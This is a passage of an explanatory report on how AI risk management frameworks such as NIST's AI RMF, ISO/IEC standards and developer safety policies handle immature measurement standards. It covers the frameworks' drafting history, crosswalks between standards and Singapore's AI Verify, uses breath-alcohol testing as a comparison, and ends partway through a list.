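# Designing AI risk management frameworks when measurement standards are immature

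## What a voluntary risk framework is and what it needs to measure

An AI risk management framework is a document that sets out steps for finding, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems. It does not certify that any particular system is safe. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all publish such frameworks. The best known in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose older work is in measurement, including units, reference materials and calibration. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it.

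The AI RMF is voluntary: NIST does not require anyone to follow it, though a law or contract may later refer to it. The *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as independent of sector and use, so a hospital buying a diagnostic tool and a company training a chatbot start from the same text. An organisation that says it follows the framework (an adopter) decides how much of it to apply.

Every organization that adopts the framework is told to measure its risks. But few AI risks have a validated measure, meaning one with evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure in the setting where people use it.

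### What counts as a risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Suppose a chatbot holds a million medical conversations a month and recommends a dangerous drug dose in one of every 100,000. About ten users a month would then see the bad advice. The harm depends on how many of them act on it and what the dose does to them. Testing the chatbot's answers measures only how often it gives the bad advice.

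NIST gives no formula for combining likelihood with severity. Many organisations multiply the two, which can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same score.

ISO 31000, the general risk standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry. The effect can be good or bad, so a product that might sell better than planned also carries risk in this sense. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, where risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. They prefer the Guide 51 definition for the most capable AI systems. A company using ISO 31000 has to include the safety of outsiders in its objectives before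 harm to them counts as a risk, whereas under Guide 51 that harm counts from the start. NIST takes from ISO 31000 the idea that impacts can be positive, but it lists individuals, communities, society and the environment among those that negative impacts can affect.

### Frameworks, standards and laws

A framework offers advice. NIST writes that the actions in the AI RMF are not a checklist, and nobody can pass or fail it. A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, contains requirements that an outside auditor can check before issuing a certificate. According to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in an online reference on software quality, organisations seeking the 42001 certificate often use the AI RMF to assess risk. The certificate covers how an organisation runs itself (its roles, reviews and records), but does not establish whether a given model is safe. A law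 binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and usually carries a penalty.

Three families of documents matter here. One is government frameworks, which include NIST's AI RMF. NIST writes profiles, which are versions of the framework adapted to one technology or sector. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

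The second family comes from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 31000 covers risk of any kind, ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the system an organization uses to manage AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the two AI standards mainly address narrow systems, built for one kind of task, because most of the work on the standards predates general-purpose models.

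The third family is developer safety policies, the frameworks companies publish for managing severe risks from their most capable models. A typical policy defines capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company that sets a threshold usually also runs the test for it. Ziosi and colleagues find that the safety practices now emerging for these models do not fully fit established risk management and may even undermine it.

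### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation writes its policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture in which people take risk seriously. Under *map*, it works out what the system is for, who will use it and where, and whom it could harm. Under *measure*, it analyses, benchmarks and monitors those risks, using numbers, qualitative judgement or both. Under *manage*, it ranks the risks, puts resources into treating them and plans for incidents.

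Once governance is in place, an organisation can carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to begin with mapping. Mapping should give them enough information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the AI system.

Much therefore depends on measurement. One outcome NIST lists under *measure* is showing that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk the organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims. This requires comparing two quantities, and NIST supplies neither. It leaves the tolerance to the organisation, or to whatever law and sector rules apply. It also concedes, in *Framing Risk*, that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where people cannot yet settle a tolerance.

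### A mature case: the breath test

Drink-driving law makes the same comparison with both quantities in place. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a driver in England and Wales commits an offence with more than 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. This limit would be of little use without a measurement standard, meaning an agreed definition of the quantity, a procedure for measuring it and a way to state the uncertainty. The International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, publishes a model regulation of this kind for its member states, *Evidential breath analysers* (2021).

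A breathalyser measures the mass of alcohol in a given volume of exhaled air, in milligrams per litre. OIML specifies air from the end of the breath because it best represents the air deep in the lungs. The instrument must show an error if the driver blows for less than three seconds or exhales less than 1.2 litres.

The reference procedure in Part 2 of OIML's *Evidential breath analysers* (2021) uses a machine in place of a driver. The machine feeds the instrument a test gas of known alcohol concentration, at 34 °C and 95 percent humidity to resemble human breath. The uncertainty in the gas concentration may be at most a third of the error that OIML permits in the instrument. To calibrate the instrument, the laboratory records its reading for each known concentration, along with the uncertainty in both values. The laboratory can then use the relation between them to convert any later reading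 into a result.

OIML limits the error of a new instrument to 0.020 milligrams per litre or 5 percent, whichever is greater, and the error of one already in service to 0.030 milligrams per litre or 7.5 percent. It also limits how much repeated readings of the same gas can vary and how far readings can drift over six months.

At the legal limit, OIML allows an in-service instrument an error of 3 micrograms per 100 millilitres. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, prosecutors should not charge a driver with this offence below 40 micrograms, and if a driver gives two specimens, the lower one counts. If an instrument reads 40 and is too high by the full OIML allowance, the true value is about 37, which is still over the limit. The British margin dates from a 1983 circular, so it wasn't derived from OIML's 2021 figures, but it protects drivers from the same kind of error.

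The limit is a separate choice, so people can argue about how much alcohol to allow without reopening the question of how to measure it. Scotland has used 22 micrograms since December 2014, under the *Road Traffic Act 1988 (Prescribed Limit) (Scotland) Regulations 2014*. In January 2026 the UK government planned to lower the limit in England and Wales to the same figure, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Road Safety Strategy plans to reduce drink-drive limit* (2026).

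Breath alcohol is only an indirect measure of danger on the road. English law has a separate offence of driving while unfit, which requires evidence of impairment. A constable can look for signs of impairment by setting the driver a series of physical tasks and judging how well they do them. Many AI tests are more like the constable's judgement than a breath analyser's reading.

### The same parts in a test for harmful advice

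In a common design for such a test, the developer collects prompts that ask for dangerous help, gives them to the model, and has people or a second model mark each answer as harmful or harmless. The score is the share of answers marked harmful.

There is no agreed definition of what counts toward that share. One team may count any answer that touches a dangerous subject, while another counts only answers that a layperson could act on. The same paragraph on drug doses might be routine for a pharmacist but lethal for a teenager. There is usually no common procedure for measuring the share either. Scores can change with the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the instructions to the grader, and each developer tends to choose these for itself.

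Calibration is even harder because no laboratory keeps an equivalent of the test gas, which would be a set of models whose true rate of harmful advice everyone accepts. A developer can check whether an automatic grader agrees with human graders, but agreement doesn't show that the humans are right.

Developers can state some of the error. If 10 answers out of 1,000 are harmful, the score is 1 percent, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. But that interval covers only the luck of the draw among similar prompts. It leaves out the grader's mistakes, and also the distance between the test prompts and what real users type, which may be much larger. (Why a score can fail to hold outside the test is a question of validity.)

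Each developer sets its own limit, if it sets one. A shared limit would not help much yet, because a score of 1 percent on one test may not represent the same level of risk as 1 percent on another.

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Shared tests on material that developers have not seen would make scores easier to compare and harder to game, but they would not by themselves determine what counts as harmful.

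### The problem in NIST's own terms

NIST's 2023 *Framing Risk* lists the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness as a challenge. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. When no adequate test exists, a developer therefore cannot offer the absence of bad results as proof of safety, nor can its critics treat the missing test as proof of danger.

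The lack of consensus is one of seven measurement challenges on NIST's list:

- Third-party software, hardware and data complicate measurement, because the company that builds a system and the company that uses it may rely on different metrics, or the builder may not disclose its own.
- Organisations have to track emergent risks and find ways to measure them.
- Reliable metrics are scarce, and those that exist can be oversimplified, open to gaming or blind to differences between affected groups.
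- A measurement early in a system's life may differ from a later one, since some risks lie dormant and grow as the system changes.
- Results from a laboratory may differ from what happens in real use.
- Some systems are inscrutable, whether because their workings are opaque or because their makers document them poorly.
- A system that replaces or assists human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to set when the AI does the task differently.

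Not all of these are unique to AI. OIML is also concerned about the gap between laboratory and roadside conditions, so it requires portable breath analysers to work from −10 °C to 45 °C and withstand falls from one metre. Engineers can list these conditions because they know roughly what will happen to a breath analyser, but the list for a general-purpose model has no obvious end. Ziosi and colleagues note that what such a model can do depends on its context, prompts and connected tools, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

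NIST addresses the measurement gap partly through documentation. In the *AI RMF Core*, it asks adopters to start with their most significant risks and to document any they will not or cannot measure. Where metrics do not yet exist, they should consider other ways of tracking the risk. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand to show that remaining risk stays within tolerance, because an adopter has no figure to compare with the tolerance for a risk it cannot measure. The same difficulty affects NIST's strongest instruction, in *Framing Risk*, that development and deployment should safely cease where a system presents unacceptable risk, including catastrophic risk. Someone in the organisation has to recognise when risk has become unacceptable, possibly without a way to measure it.

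## How a voluntary framework is written

Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. Under section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, NIST had two years to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI systems, working with companies and other agencies, and must update it periodically. Congress specified that the framework should:

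- provide standards, guidelines, best practices and methods for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks;
- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, such as safety, fairness and explainability;
- provide case studies of organisations putting the framework into practice;
- align with international standards, as appropriate;
- incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices;
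- not require anyone to use specific information or communications technology products.

NIST could not incorporate standards for measuring trustworthiness that nobody had yet agreed on. In the same section of the statute, Congress allowed NIST to support measurement research, including work on benchmarks for safety assurance, but set no deadline for it. Congress did set a deadline for the framework, so NIST had to deliver it before the measures it would depend on were available.

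### Eighteen months of drafts and comments

NIST began with a request for information on 29 July 2021. It first asked for replies by 19 August, then extended the deadline to 15 September because stakeholders wanted more time, as it explained in a second notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). The first of three workshops followed on 19–21 October, according to the timeline in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021).

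On 13 December 2021, NIST published a plan for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. It proposed three components, modelled on NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework: a core of activities and outcomes, profiles for particular uses, and "implementation tiers". The tiers were meant to help an organisation judge and communicate whether its processes and resources were sufficient for the risks it faced. NIST left them out of the first draft, on 17 March 2022, and offered to restore them if commenters found them helpful. Version 1.0 has no tiers, so outsiders have no common scale for comparing adopters.

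NIST discussed the first draft at a workshop on 29–31 March and took written comments until 29 April. It published the second draft on 18 August, took comments until 29 September and held a final workshop on 18–19 October. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the two-year deadline. By NIST's count, more than 240 organisations contributed.

Anyone could comment by email, and NIST published the comments. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists consultancies, insurers' associations, a computing society's policy committee, individual researchers and at least one anonymous commenter. NIST called the process consensus-driven, but commenters had no vote, and NIST staff decided which suggestions to take. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked at several stages for a separate "respond" function to deal with incidents,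 but NIST kept incident response inside the *manage* function.

### The core, the Playbook and the profiles

The core divides each of the four functions into categories and each category into subcategories. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories. *Govern* has 19 subcategories, *map* 18, *measure* 22 and *manage* 13.

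Each subcategory describes an outcome. MAP 1.5, for example, describes an organisation that has determined and documented its risk tolerances. NIST chose this style early, promising a "catalog of outcomes and approaches" in the concept paper instead of uniform requirements. It also promised metrics there, and repeated that promise among the framework's aims in an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In the framework's core, NIST tells adopters to choose metrics but does not supply a set.

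The Playbook, an online companion that is also optional, gives more practical advice, with suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading for each subcategory. When NIST released the second draft of the framework, the draft Playbook covered only *govern* and *map*, and NIST (2022) promised the material on *measure* and *manage* for later. People commenting on the draft framework therefore had no suggested actions to help them judge its measurement provisions. The first complete Playbook appeared on 30 March 2023, two months after the framework. NIST plans to update the Playbook after finishing the framework revision that the White House ordered in 2025.

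Profiles adapt the core to a particular setting, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as possible examples. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risk today and a target profile of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gaps. NIST prescribes no template, and other bodies can write profiles, as the US State Department did for human rights (NIST, 2025).

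NIST wrote the generative AI profile itself. It posted a draft on 29 April 2024, and commenters included Amazon, the American Bankers Association and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception (NIST, 2024). The July 2024 version covers 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), harmful bias and information that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. NIST could add these within months because it did not have to revise the core. The critical-infrastructure profile, begun in April 2026, will adapt the same core to a group of sectors.

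### How the wording on measurement changed

The instructions on what to measure became more permissive as drafting went on.

| Version | Which risks to measure | What to do about risks that are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, December 2021 | All listed risks, "where possible" | No separate instruction |
| First draft, March 2022 | All listed risks, with numbers or qualitative judgement | Track them over time |
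| Second draft, August 2022 | The most significant risks | Consider ways to track them, and document any that the organisation will not measure |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 | Risks found in mapping, starting with the most significant | Consider ways to track them, and document any that the organisation will not or cannot measure |

NIST's second draft still contained a conflicting provision in GOVERN 1.3, under which an organisation was to measure all its significant risks. Version 1.0 dropped that provision but made the safety provision more demanding. The second draft had called for evidence that a system was safe and could fail safely, and version 1.0 added that the remaining risk must not exceed the organisation's tolerance. Under *manage*, NIST defines remaining risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which an adopter cannot calculate if some of those risks have not been measured.

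NIST's first draft had a passage on risk thresholds, meaning values that trigger a response. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade gave an example in notes on NIST's draft. If a customer service chatbot might anger customers, the company could count how many ask for a human each day and launch a review when the count reaches 20. The second draft and version 1.0 instead have a passage on risk tolerance, which need not be a number. NIST declined in every draft to set the level itself.

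Two of the best-known sentences in version 1.0 of NIST's framework closely match a request from ITI, an industry group. In its comments on the second draft, ITI asked NIST to acknowledge the lack of consensus on measurement methods and to make clear that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is "high or infinite". Neither point was in the second draft's passage on risk measurement, and both are in version 1.0. NIST made one important change to ITI's wording, writing that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high *or low*.

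### MEASURE 1.1 in practice

In MEASURE 1.1, the first subcategory under *measure*, NIST tells adopters to choose their metrics and document the gaps. The Playbook chapter *Measure* contains 12 suggested actions and five questions to answer in writing for this subcategory alone.

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about medicines. Its staff identify three risks: the chatbot may give wrong doses, it may answer worse in Spanish than in English, and it may reassure patients who then put off seeing a doctor. The hospital can test for wrong doses and language differences by having pharmacists mark answers to the same questions in both languages. It has no easy way to measure delayed care, because it doesn't see what patients do after they close the page.

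If the hospital follows the Playbook, it will have on file:

- the metrics it chose, such as the share of 500 answers that pharmacists mark as unsafe, with its reasons for choosing them;
- the metrics it considered but did not use;
- the limits of acceptable performance, and what staff will do if the chatbot falls outside them;
- the results from before launch, and a comparison with performance afterwards;
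- a note that it does not measure delayed care, with a justification.

With this, an investigator can find out what the hospital knew if a patient comes to harm, and a later team can see which risk still needs a measure. But the hospital chose the 500 questions and the acceptable limit, and another hospital could choose 50 questions and a limit five times as high.

The hospital could also have put wrong doses on the unmeasured list and given the cost of pharmacists' time as its justification. MEASURE 1.1 treats risks that an adopter *will not* measure the same as those it *cannot* measure. The Playbook calls for a justification but has no criteria for a good one. The provision mentions only documentation, so an adopter that ignores the Playbook could record the gap without giving a reason.

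### Committees and companies

ISO and IEC write their AI standards through a joint committee whose members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. Experts prepare drafts in working groups, and the national bodies comment and vote. A draft passes the main ballots if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The committee has to try to resolve sustained objections, but consensus does not require unanimity.

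A hospital or civil rights group that dislikes an ISO/IEC draft usually has to persuade its national body to object, or get a seat on that body's own committee. This is harder than sending NIST an email. On the other hand, a coalition of national bodies can block a standard, which no number of emails could do to the AI RMF. The process is also slower, typically taking about three years from proposal to publication. When ITI commented on NIST's second draft, the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk, 23894, had already reached its final draft. ITI urged NIST to align with it, partly so that companies would not have to work with two vocabularies. (NIST published crosswalks, tables that pair the provisions of different documents, alongside version 1.0.)

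A company can write its own safety policy without outside agreement. Staff draft the text, executives review it and, in some companies, the board approves it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The board had to approve any update, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to elect some of its directors. Employees can object during drafting, and directors can refuse to approve the policy. Customers, rival companies and the public usually see it only once it is finished. The company sets the timetable, so drafting can take weeks or more than a year.

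A company can write a much more specific framework than NIST or an ISO/IEC committee can, because so few people have to agree on it. It can name a capability threshold, choose the test for it and commit to particular safeguards. It knows its own models and does not need wording that also suits a bank or a hospital. But the people who approve a precise commitment can also weaken it, which a company cannot do alone to an ISO/IEC requirement.

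### Is the wording too general?

One criticism of the AI RMF is that almost any practice can comply with it. A hospital that doesn't measure its chatbot's wrong doses can still follow MEASURE 1.1 by documenting that it doesn't measure them. The hospital would struggle to show that the chatbot is safe under MEASURE 2.6, but it can skip that subcategory because adopters choose which ones to apply.

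Some of the pressure for more specific guidance came from industry. ITI complained that NIST's second draft still lacked risk evaluation criteria, which it had requested throughout the process. It wanted a method for judging how risky a given use was and which steps should follow, but did not want NIST to label whole sectors high-risk. In his notes on the second draft, McClean objected to the concession that a framework may not be readily applicable where people cannot agree on a risk tolerance, and thought simple guidance on setting one would be more helpful. He had also found it odd that the first draft's *measure* function mentioned performance metrics but not metrics for likelihood and impact, the two components of risk.

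The reply is that precise metrics would have been arbitrary in 2023. ITI argued that people were still learning what the risks were, how likely and severe they might be and how to measure them, and that not every measure of risk is meaningful. ITI's members had an interest in avoiding strict tests, but the drafts support the argument. The first draft gave precision, recall and the F1 score as standard metrics for accuracy. These suit a system that sorts items into categories, such as a spam filter. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, recall is the share of all spam that the filter flags, and the F1 score combines the two. They are much less informative about a chatbot's free-form answers, which can be partly right, or accurate but dangerous. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after comments on the second draft had closed. If NIST had required those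 metrics, its framework would have been poorly suited to the systems that were about to spread fastest.

A uniform list would also have fit many older systems poorly. McClean pointed out that a self-driving truck is unlikely to need regular privacy reviews, and he asked how anyone would compare a measure of how well a model is explained with a measure of safety risk.

This reply is convincing about numerical metrics and limits, but it does not justify all of the general wording. NIST could have separated risks that an adopter cannot measure from those it prefers not to. It could have used MEASURE 1.1 itself to ask for a justification of each gap, a date for reviewing the gap, and approval from someone outside the project team. ITI had itself asked for guidance on reasonable steps for treating a risk that nobody can measure. These additions would not have required a validated measure and could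 have stayed voluntary.

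## How a framework is mapped to existing standards

An organisation that adopts the AI RMF often already has other rules to follow. A software company may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, maintain a set of cybersecurity controls and sell to customers in Singapore who want to see test reports. If its staff treat each document as a separate list of requirements, they will write the same risk assessment several times. With a crosswalk between the documents, they can write it once and see which other requirements it counts towards.

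Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) said it mapped its own testing framework to the AI RMF partly so that companies would spend less on meeting multiple requirements. Drafters also have a reason to produce a crosswalk, because it goes some way towards the alignment with international standards that Congress wanted from NIST and requires no changes to either document.

A crosswalk can also help an adopter identify what it has not done. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe NIST's method for mapping one document to another. One purpose of such a mapping is to show which parts of a second standard the first does not address. They wrote the method for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other kinds.

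### Building the table

Before comparing anything, Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to write down who will use the mapping table and why, what kinds of provision it covers, which direction it runs in and how complete it should be. One sentence can be enough to record this. For example, a security chief may need to know how far meeting standard A's requirements will satisfy standard B's recommendations.

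The mappers then choose a unit of comparison. In the AI RMF they could use the four functions, the 19 categories or the 72 subcategories. A standard with 100 provisions would then give 400, 1,900 or 7,200 possible pairs. Mapping by function is quick but not very informative, since almost any management standard has something that fits under *govern*. Mapping by subcategory is more useful but takes much longer.

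The mapper then pairs items in the framework with items in the standard. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of tenuous ones loses its value. They also suggest checking the pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals relationships the mapper missed. For each pair, the mapper records a reason and, in most styles of mapping, a label for the relationship. Other experts should review a sample early to limit the effect of one person's bias.

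NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) describes a formal process that comes next for cybersecurity and privacy mappings. NIST screens the table and opens it to public review for 30 days. The developer addresses the comments and updates the table from time to time. NIST archives the table when nobody maintains or needs it any more.

The process for AI RMF crosswalks is lighter. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, staff check that a crosswalk table reflects the AI RMF accurately, maps it to a document freely available online and does not advertise a product. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the other document or that either document covers everything in the other.

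Tables also go out of date. NIST based its first crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, from January 2023, on the final draft of that standard, and did not replace the crosswalk with a revised version until August 2025. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 also uses a final draft. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) dates the finished standard to December 2023. Final drafts rarely change much before publication, but a careful user still has to check the table against the published standard. NIST is now revising the AI RMF, so every table on the list could need another review.

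### Five ways two provisions can relate

NIST's method borrows its main labels from set theory. Take an invented provision A: "Test the chatbot for wrong doses before launch." Its relation to a provision B in another document could be any of these:

| Relation of A to B | Invented provision B |
|---|---|
| Equal | Before release, check the chatbot for dosing errors. |
| Subset of | Test the chatbot for wrong doses before launch and every month afterwards. |
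| Superset of | Test the chatbot for wrong children's doses before launch. |
| Intersects with | Test the chatbot for wrong children's doses before launch and every month afterwards. |
| No relationship | Publish the name of the chatbot's supplier. |

A hospital that already meets B can conclude that it meets A only if A equals B or is a subset of it. Otherwise, it has more work to do.

The label depends on what the mapper compares. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish between comparing the provisions' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) and the results of carrying them out (functional). In their example, two NIST provisions on managing identities and credentials are nearly identical, but one covers "users" and the other "individuals". The two intersect if compared by wording. If compared by meaning, they are equal when both documents use the two words for the same people, but one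 is a subset of the other when users are only some of the individuals.

A table can also have no labels. Scarfone and colleagues consider this suitable when the goal is to point readers to more information or when the mappers have little time. But if a company uses such a table as evidence of compliance, readers can't tell a slight overlap from an equal provision. Software can remove the labels from a table quickly, but an expert has to reread both documents to restore them.

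### The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

Microsoft provided the crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST lists. It has no labels, and it lists at least one ISO/IEC clause for each of the 72 subcategories. It includes the full text of the AI RMF provisions but only the titles of the clauses. Many of the clauses come from Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls in Annex A under matching numbers. ISO sells the standard, so readers who have not bought it can see only the clause titles.

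MEASURE 2.5 calls for an adopter to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its performance generalises. Microsoft pairs it with four clauses, including B.6.2.4 on verification and validation. Under the matching requirement, as quoted in University of Edinburgh teaching slides, an organisation must define and document its verification and validation measures and specify criteria for using them. *A.6.2.4*, a page by the compliance vendor Cyberday, has a similar paraphrase under that number. A company could meet this requirement and still fall short of MEASURE 2.5, which calls for a good result, if its system turned out to perform badly. "Intersects with" is therefore probably the right label for the relationship between the two.

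The row for MEASURE 1.1, on choosing metrics, lists two clauses: 6.1.1, headed "General", and 6.1.2, on AI risk assessment. Clause 6.1.2 is stricter than NIST's text in one respect, because it requires an assessment process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. But it has no counterpart to NIST's instruction to document the risks that an adopter will not or cannot measure. A certified company that relied on this row could therefore omit that documentation, the only part of MEASURE 1.1 that deals with missing measures. The row also leaves out clause 9.1, even though that clause has "measurement" in its title and Microsoft pairs it with other subcategories.

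MEASURE 3.2 is about tracking risks that existing techniques cannot easily assess. Microsoft pairs it with clauses on event logs, operation and monitoring, and continual improvement. Logs could help track such a risk, but a company can keep them for years without considering which of its risks have no metric.

South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, TTA (2024), came to the opposite conclusion when it compared the AI RMF with its own guidebook for developers, entering "No equivalent item" for MEASURE 3.2. The guidebook also has an item on logging, but TTA paired it with MEASURE 2.4, on monitoring a system in use. Much of the apparent difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and the guidebook on this point may therefore come from how generously each mapper counted items as equivalent.

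The Microsoft table also has minor errors. It lists GOVERN 5.2 twice with different clauses, and it gives clause B.3.2 the title "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another. A user who has only the titles cannot easily tell which one is right.

### Counting coverage

People often summarize a crosswalk with a single coverage figure. In a hypothetical example, 60 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories overlap with a given standard, but only 40 are equal to or fully contained in one of its provisions. Coverage is 83 percent by the looser count and 56 percent by the stricter one. A table that doesn't label the type of each match supports only the looser figure. A company using it is most likely to think it has finished when it hasn't on the 20 subcategories that overlap only partly.

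Coverage also depends on the direction of the mapping. TTA found a match for 63 of the 67 items in its guidebook (94 percent), but for only 53 of the 72 AI RMF subcategories (74 percent). A developer who saw only the higher figure might not realise that 19 subcategories had no counterpart, including setting a risk tolerance (MAP 1.5) and checking whether metrics are appropriate (MEASURE 1.2).

Even 74 percent overstates the overlap, because some of the matches are weak. TTA pairs MEASURE 2.6, which is about showing that a system is safe, with only one guidebook item, a question about whether the developer has obtained a simulator if the system needs a virtual test environment. Its only match for MEASURE 1.1 is a question about whether the dataset comes from a trustworthy source.

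Labels help only if the mapper applies them strictly. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) labels every pair between the AI RMF and a private catalogue of security controls. It labels MEASURE 1.1 "equal" to a control on developing, reporting and monitoring performance measures for a security programme. That control does not mention AI risks, whether measured or not. The mapping also labels MEASURE 1.2, on reassessing metrics and controls, "equal" to the same control. The two labels cannot both be right, because MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 1.2 would then be equal to each other, and they are not.

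A crosswalk can be more useful when it leaves cells blank than when it fills them with loose matches. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, from the US committee for ISO/IEC's AI standards, compares the AI RMF's 19 categories with a draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It leaves eight categories blank, including MEASURE 1, on choosing methods and metrics, and all four categories under *manage*. A company that has completed an impact assessment can see from these blanks that it still has to decide how to measure the impacts and what to do about them.

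### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit, so it differs in kind from the AI RMF. It uses process checks and technical tests to cover 11 principles, such as transparency, robustness and fairness.

In a process check under the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a company reads the desired outcome, the step to take and the evidence to keep, then marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable". One such step is to identify the technical and business metrics for assessing a model, with internal documentation as the evidence. A technical test produces a result from the model itself. For example, the software can calculate how much each input feature contributed to a decision.

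The first crosswalk, which NIST (2023) developed with IMDA, pairs AI Verify's provisions with the AI RMF's 19 categories. It has no labels, and some rows are very broad. For example, MEASURE 2, on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics, has entries under all 11 principles. A user can tell that both documents cover evaluation, but not which check would satisfy which outcome.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S* explains that AI Verify's technical tests have not, strictly speaking, been mapped to the AI RMF, because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to map them to. A company can still use the tests to help reach an AI RMF outcome. For MEASURE 2.11, on fairness, it could use the AI Verify software to calculate statistical parity, which compares how often different groups receive a favourable result.

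AI Verify has no pass mark, so a company that uses both documents gets a test procedure and a numerical result but still has to set its own limit. In 2023 the toolkit worked only for models that classify items or predict values, so it could not test a chatbot.

The AI Verify framework now also covers generative AI, and NIST (2025) lists a newer crosswalk between it and the generative AI profile. The crosswalk maps the profile action by action, in more than 200 rows. In places, the profile is more detailed than AI Verify. For example, all four of the profile's actions under MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, map to the same AI Verify process.

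The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) also links AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001. A company could therefore try to map the AI RMF to AI Verify through the ISO/IEC standard. Scarfone and colleagues caution against inferring relationships across mappings in this way, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. This method could also link an AI RMF provision to an AI Verify check that has nothing in common with it. For example, the provision may overlap with an ISO/IEC clause because both cover staff training, while the check overlaps with the same clause because both cover record-keeping.

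### The same word for different tests

Two documents can use the same word for different measurements, and careful labelling does not solve this problem. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that robustness in AI Verify means that a system still functions despite unexpected input. iTeh Standards' catalogue summary of *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, an overview of testing AI systems, refers instead to robustness to concept drift, bias and poor data. Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship that a model learned from its training data.

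A hospital could test its medicines chatbot for unexpected input by misspelling drug names. To test for something like drift, it could check whether the chatbot's answers are still correct after doctors change a recommended dose. A chatbot that copes with nearly every misspelling may still recommend the old dose. If each document simply required "robustness testing", a mapper comparing the wording would call the provisions equivalent, and the hospital might run only one of the tests.

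The functional comparison in NIST's method is meant to catch this, because it covers what happens when someone carries out each provision. But the mapper needs to know what the tests are, and neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a robustness test. Rules for breath analysers are easier to compare. If two countries require OIML's test procedure, a mapper can point to the same measurement when labelling their rules equal. A crosswalk cannot create an agreed measure that neither document contains, though new testing standards for AI may eventually provide one.

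Two documents can also agree because they share an outdated assumption. In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow systems. They argue that risk managers must look beyond intended uses when they deal with the most capable general-purpose models. A close match between two provisions on "intended use" is much less reassuring for a model that people use for law, medicine and programming than for a system that reads X-rays. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 is better on this point because it has clauses on unintended uses and foreseeable misuse.

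Ziosi and colleagues go through risk management from planning to mitigation and sort the open problems into three classes:

- **Lack of consensus:** scientists or engineers do not yet agree on the answer.
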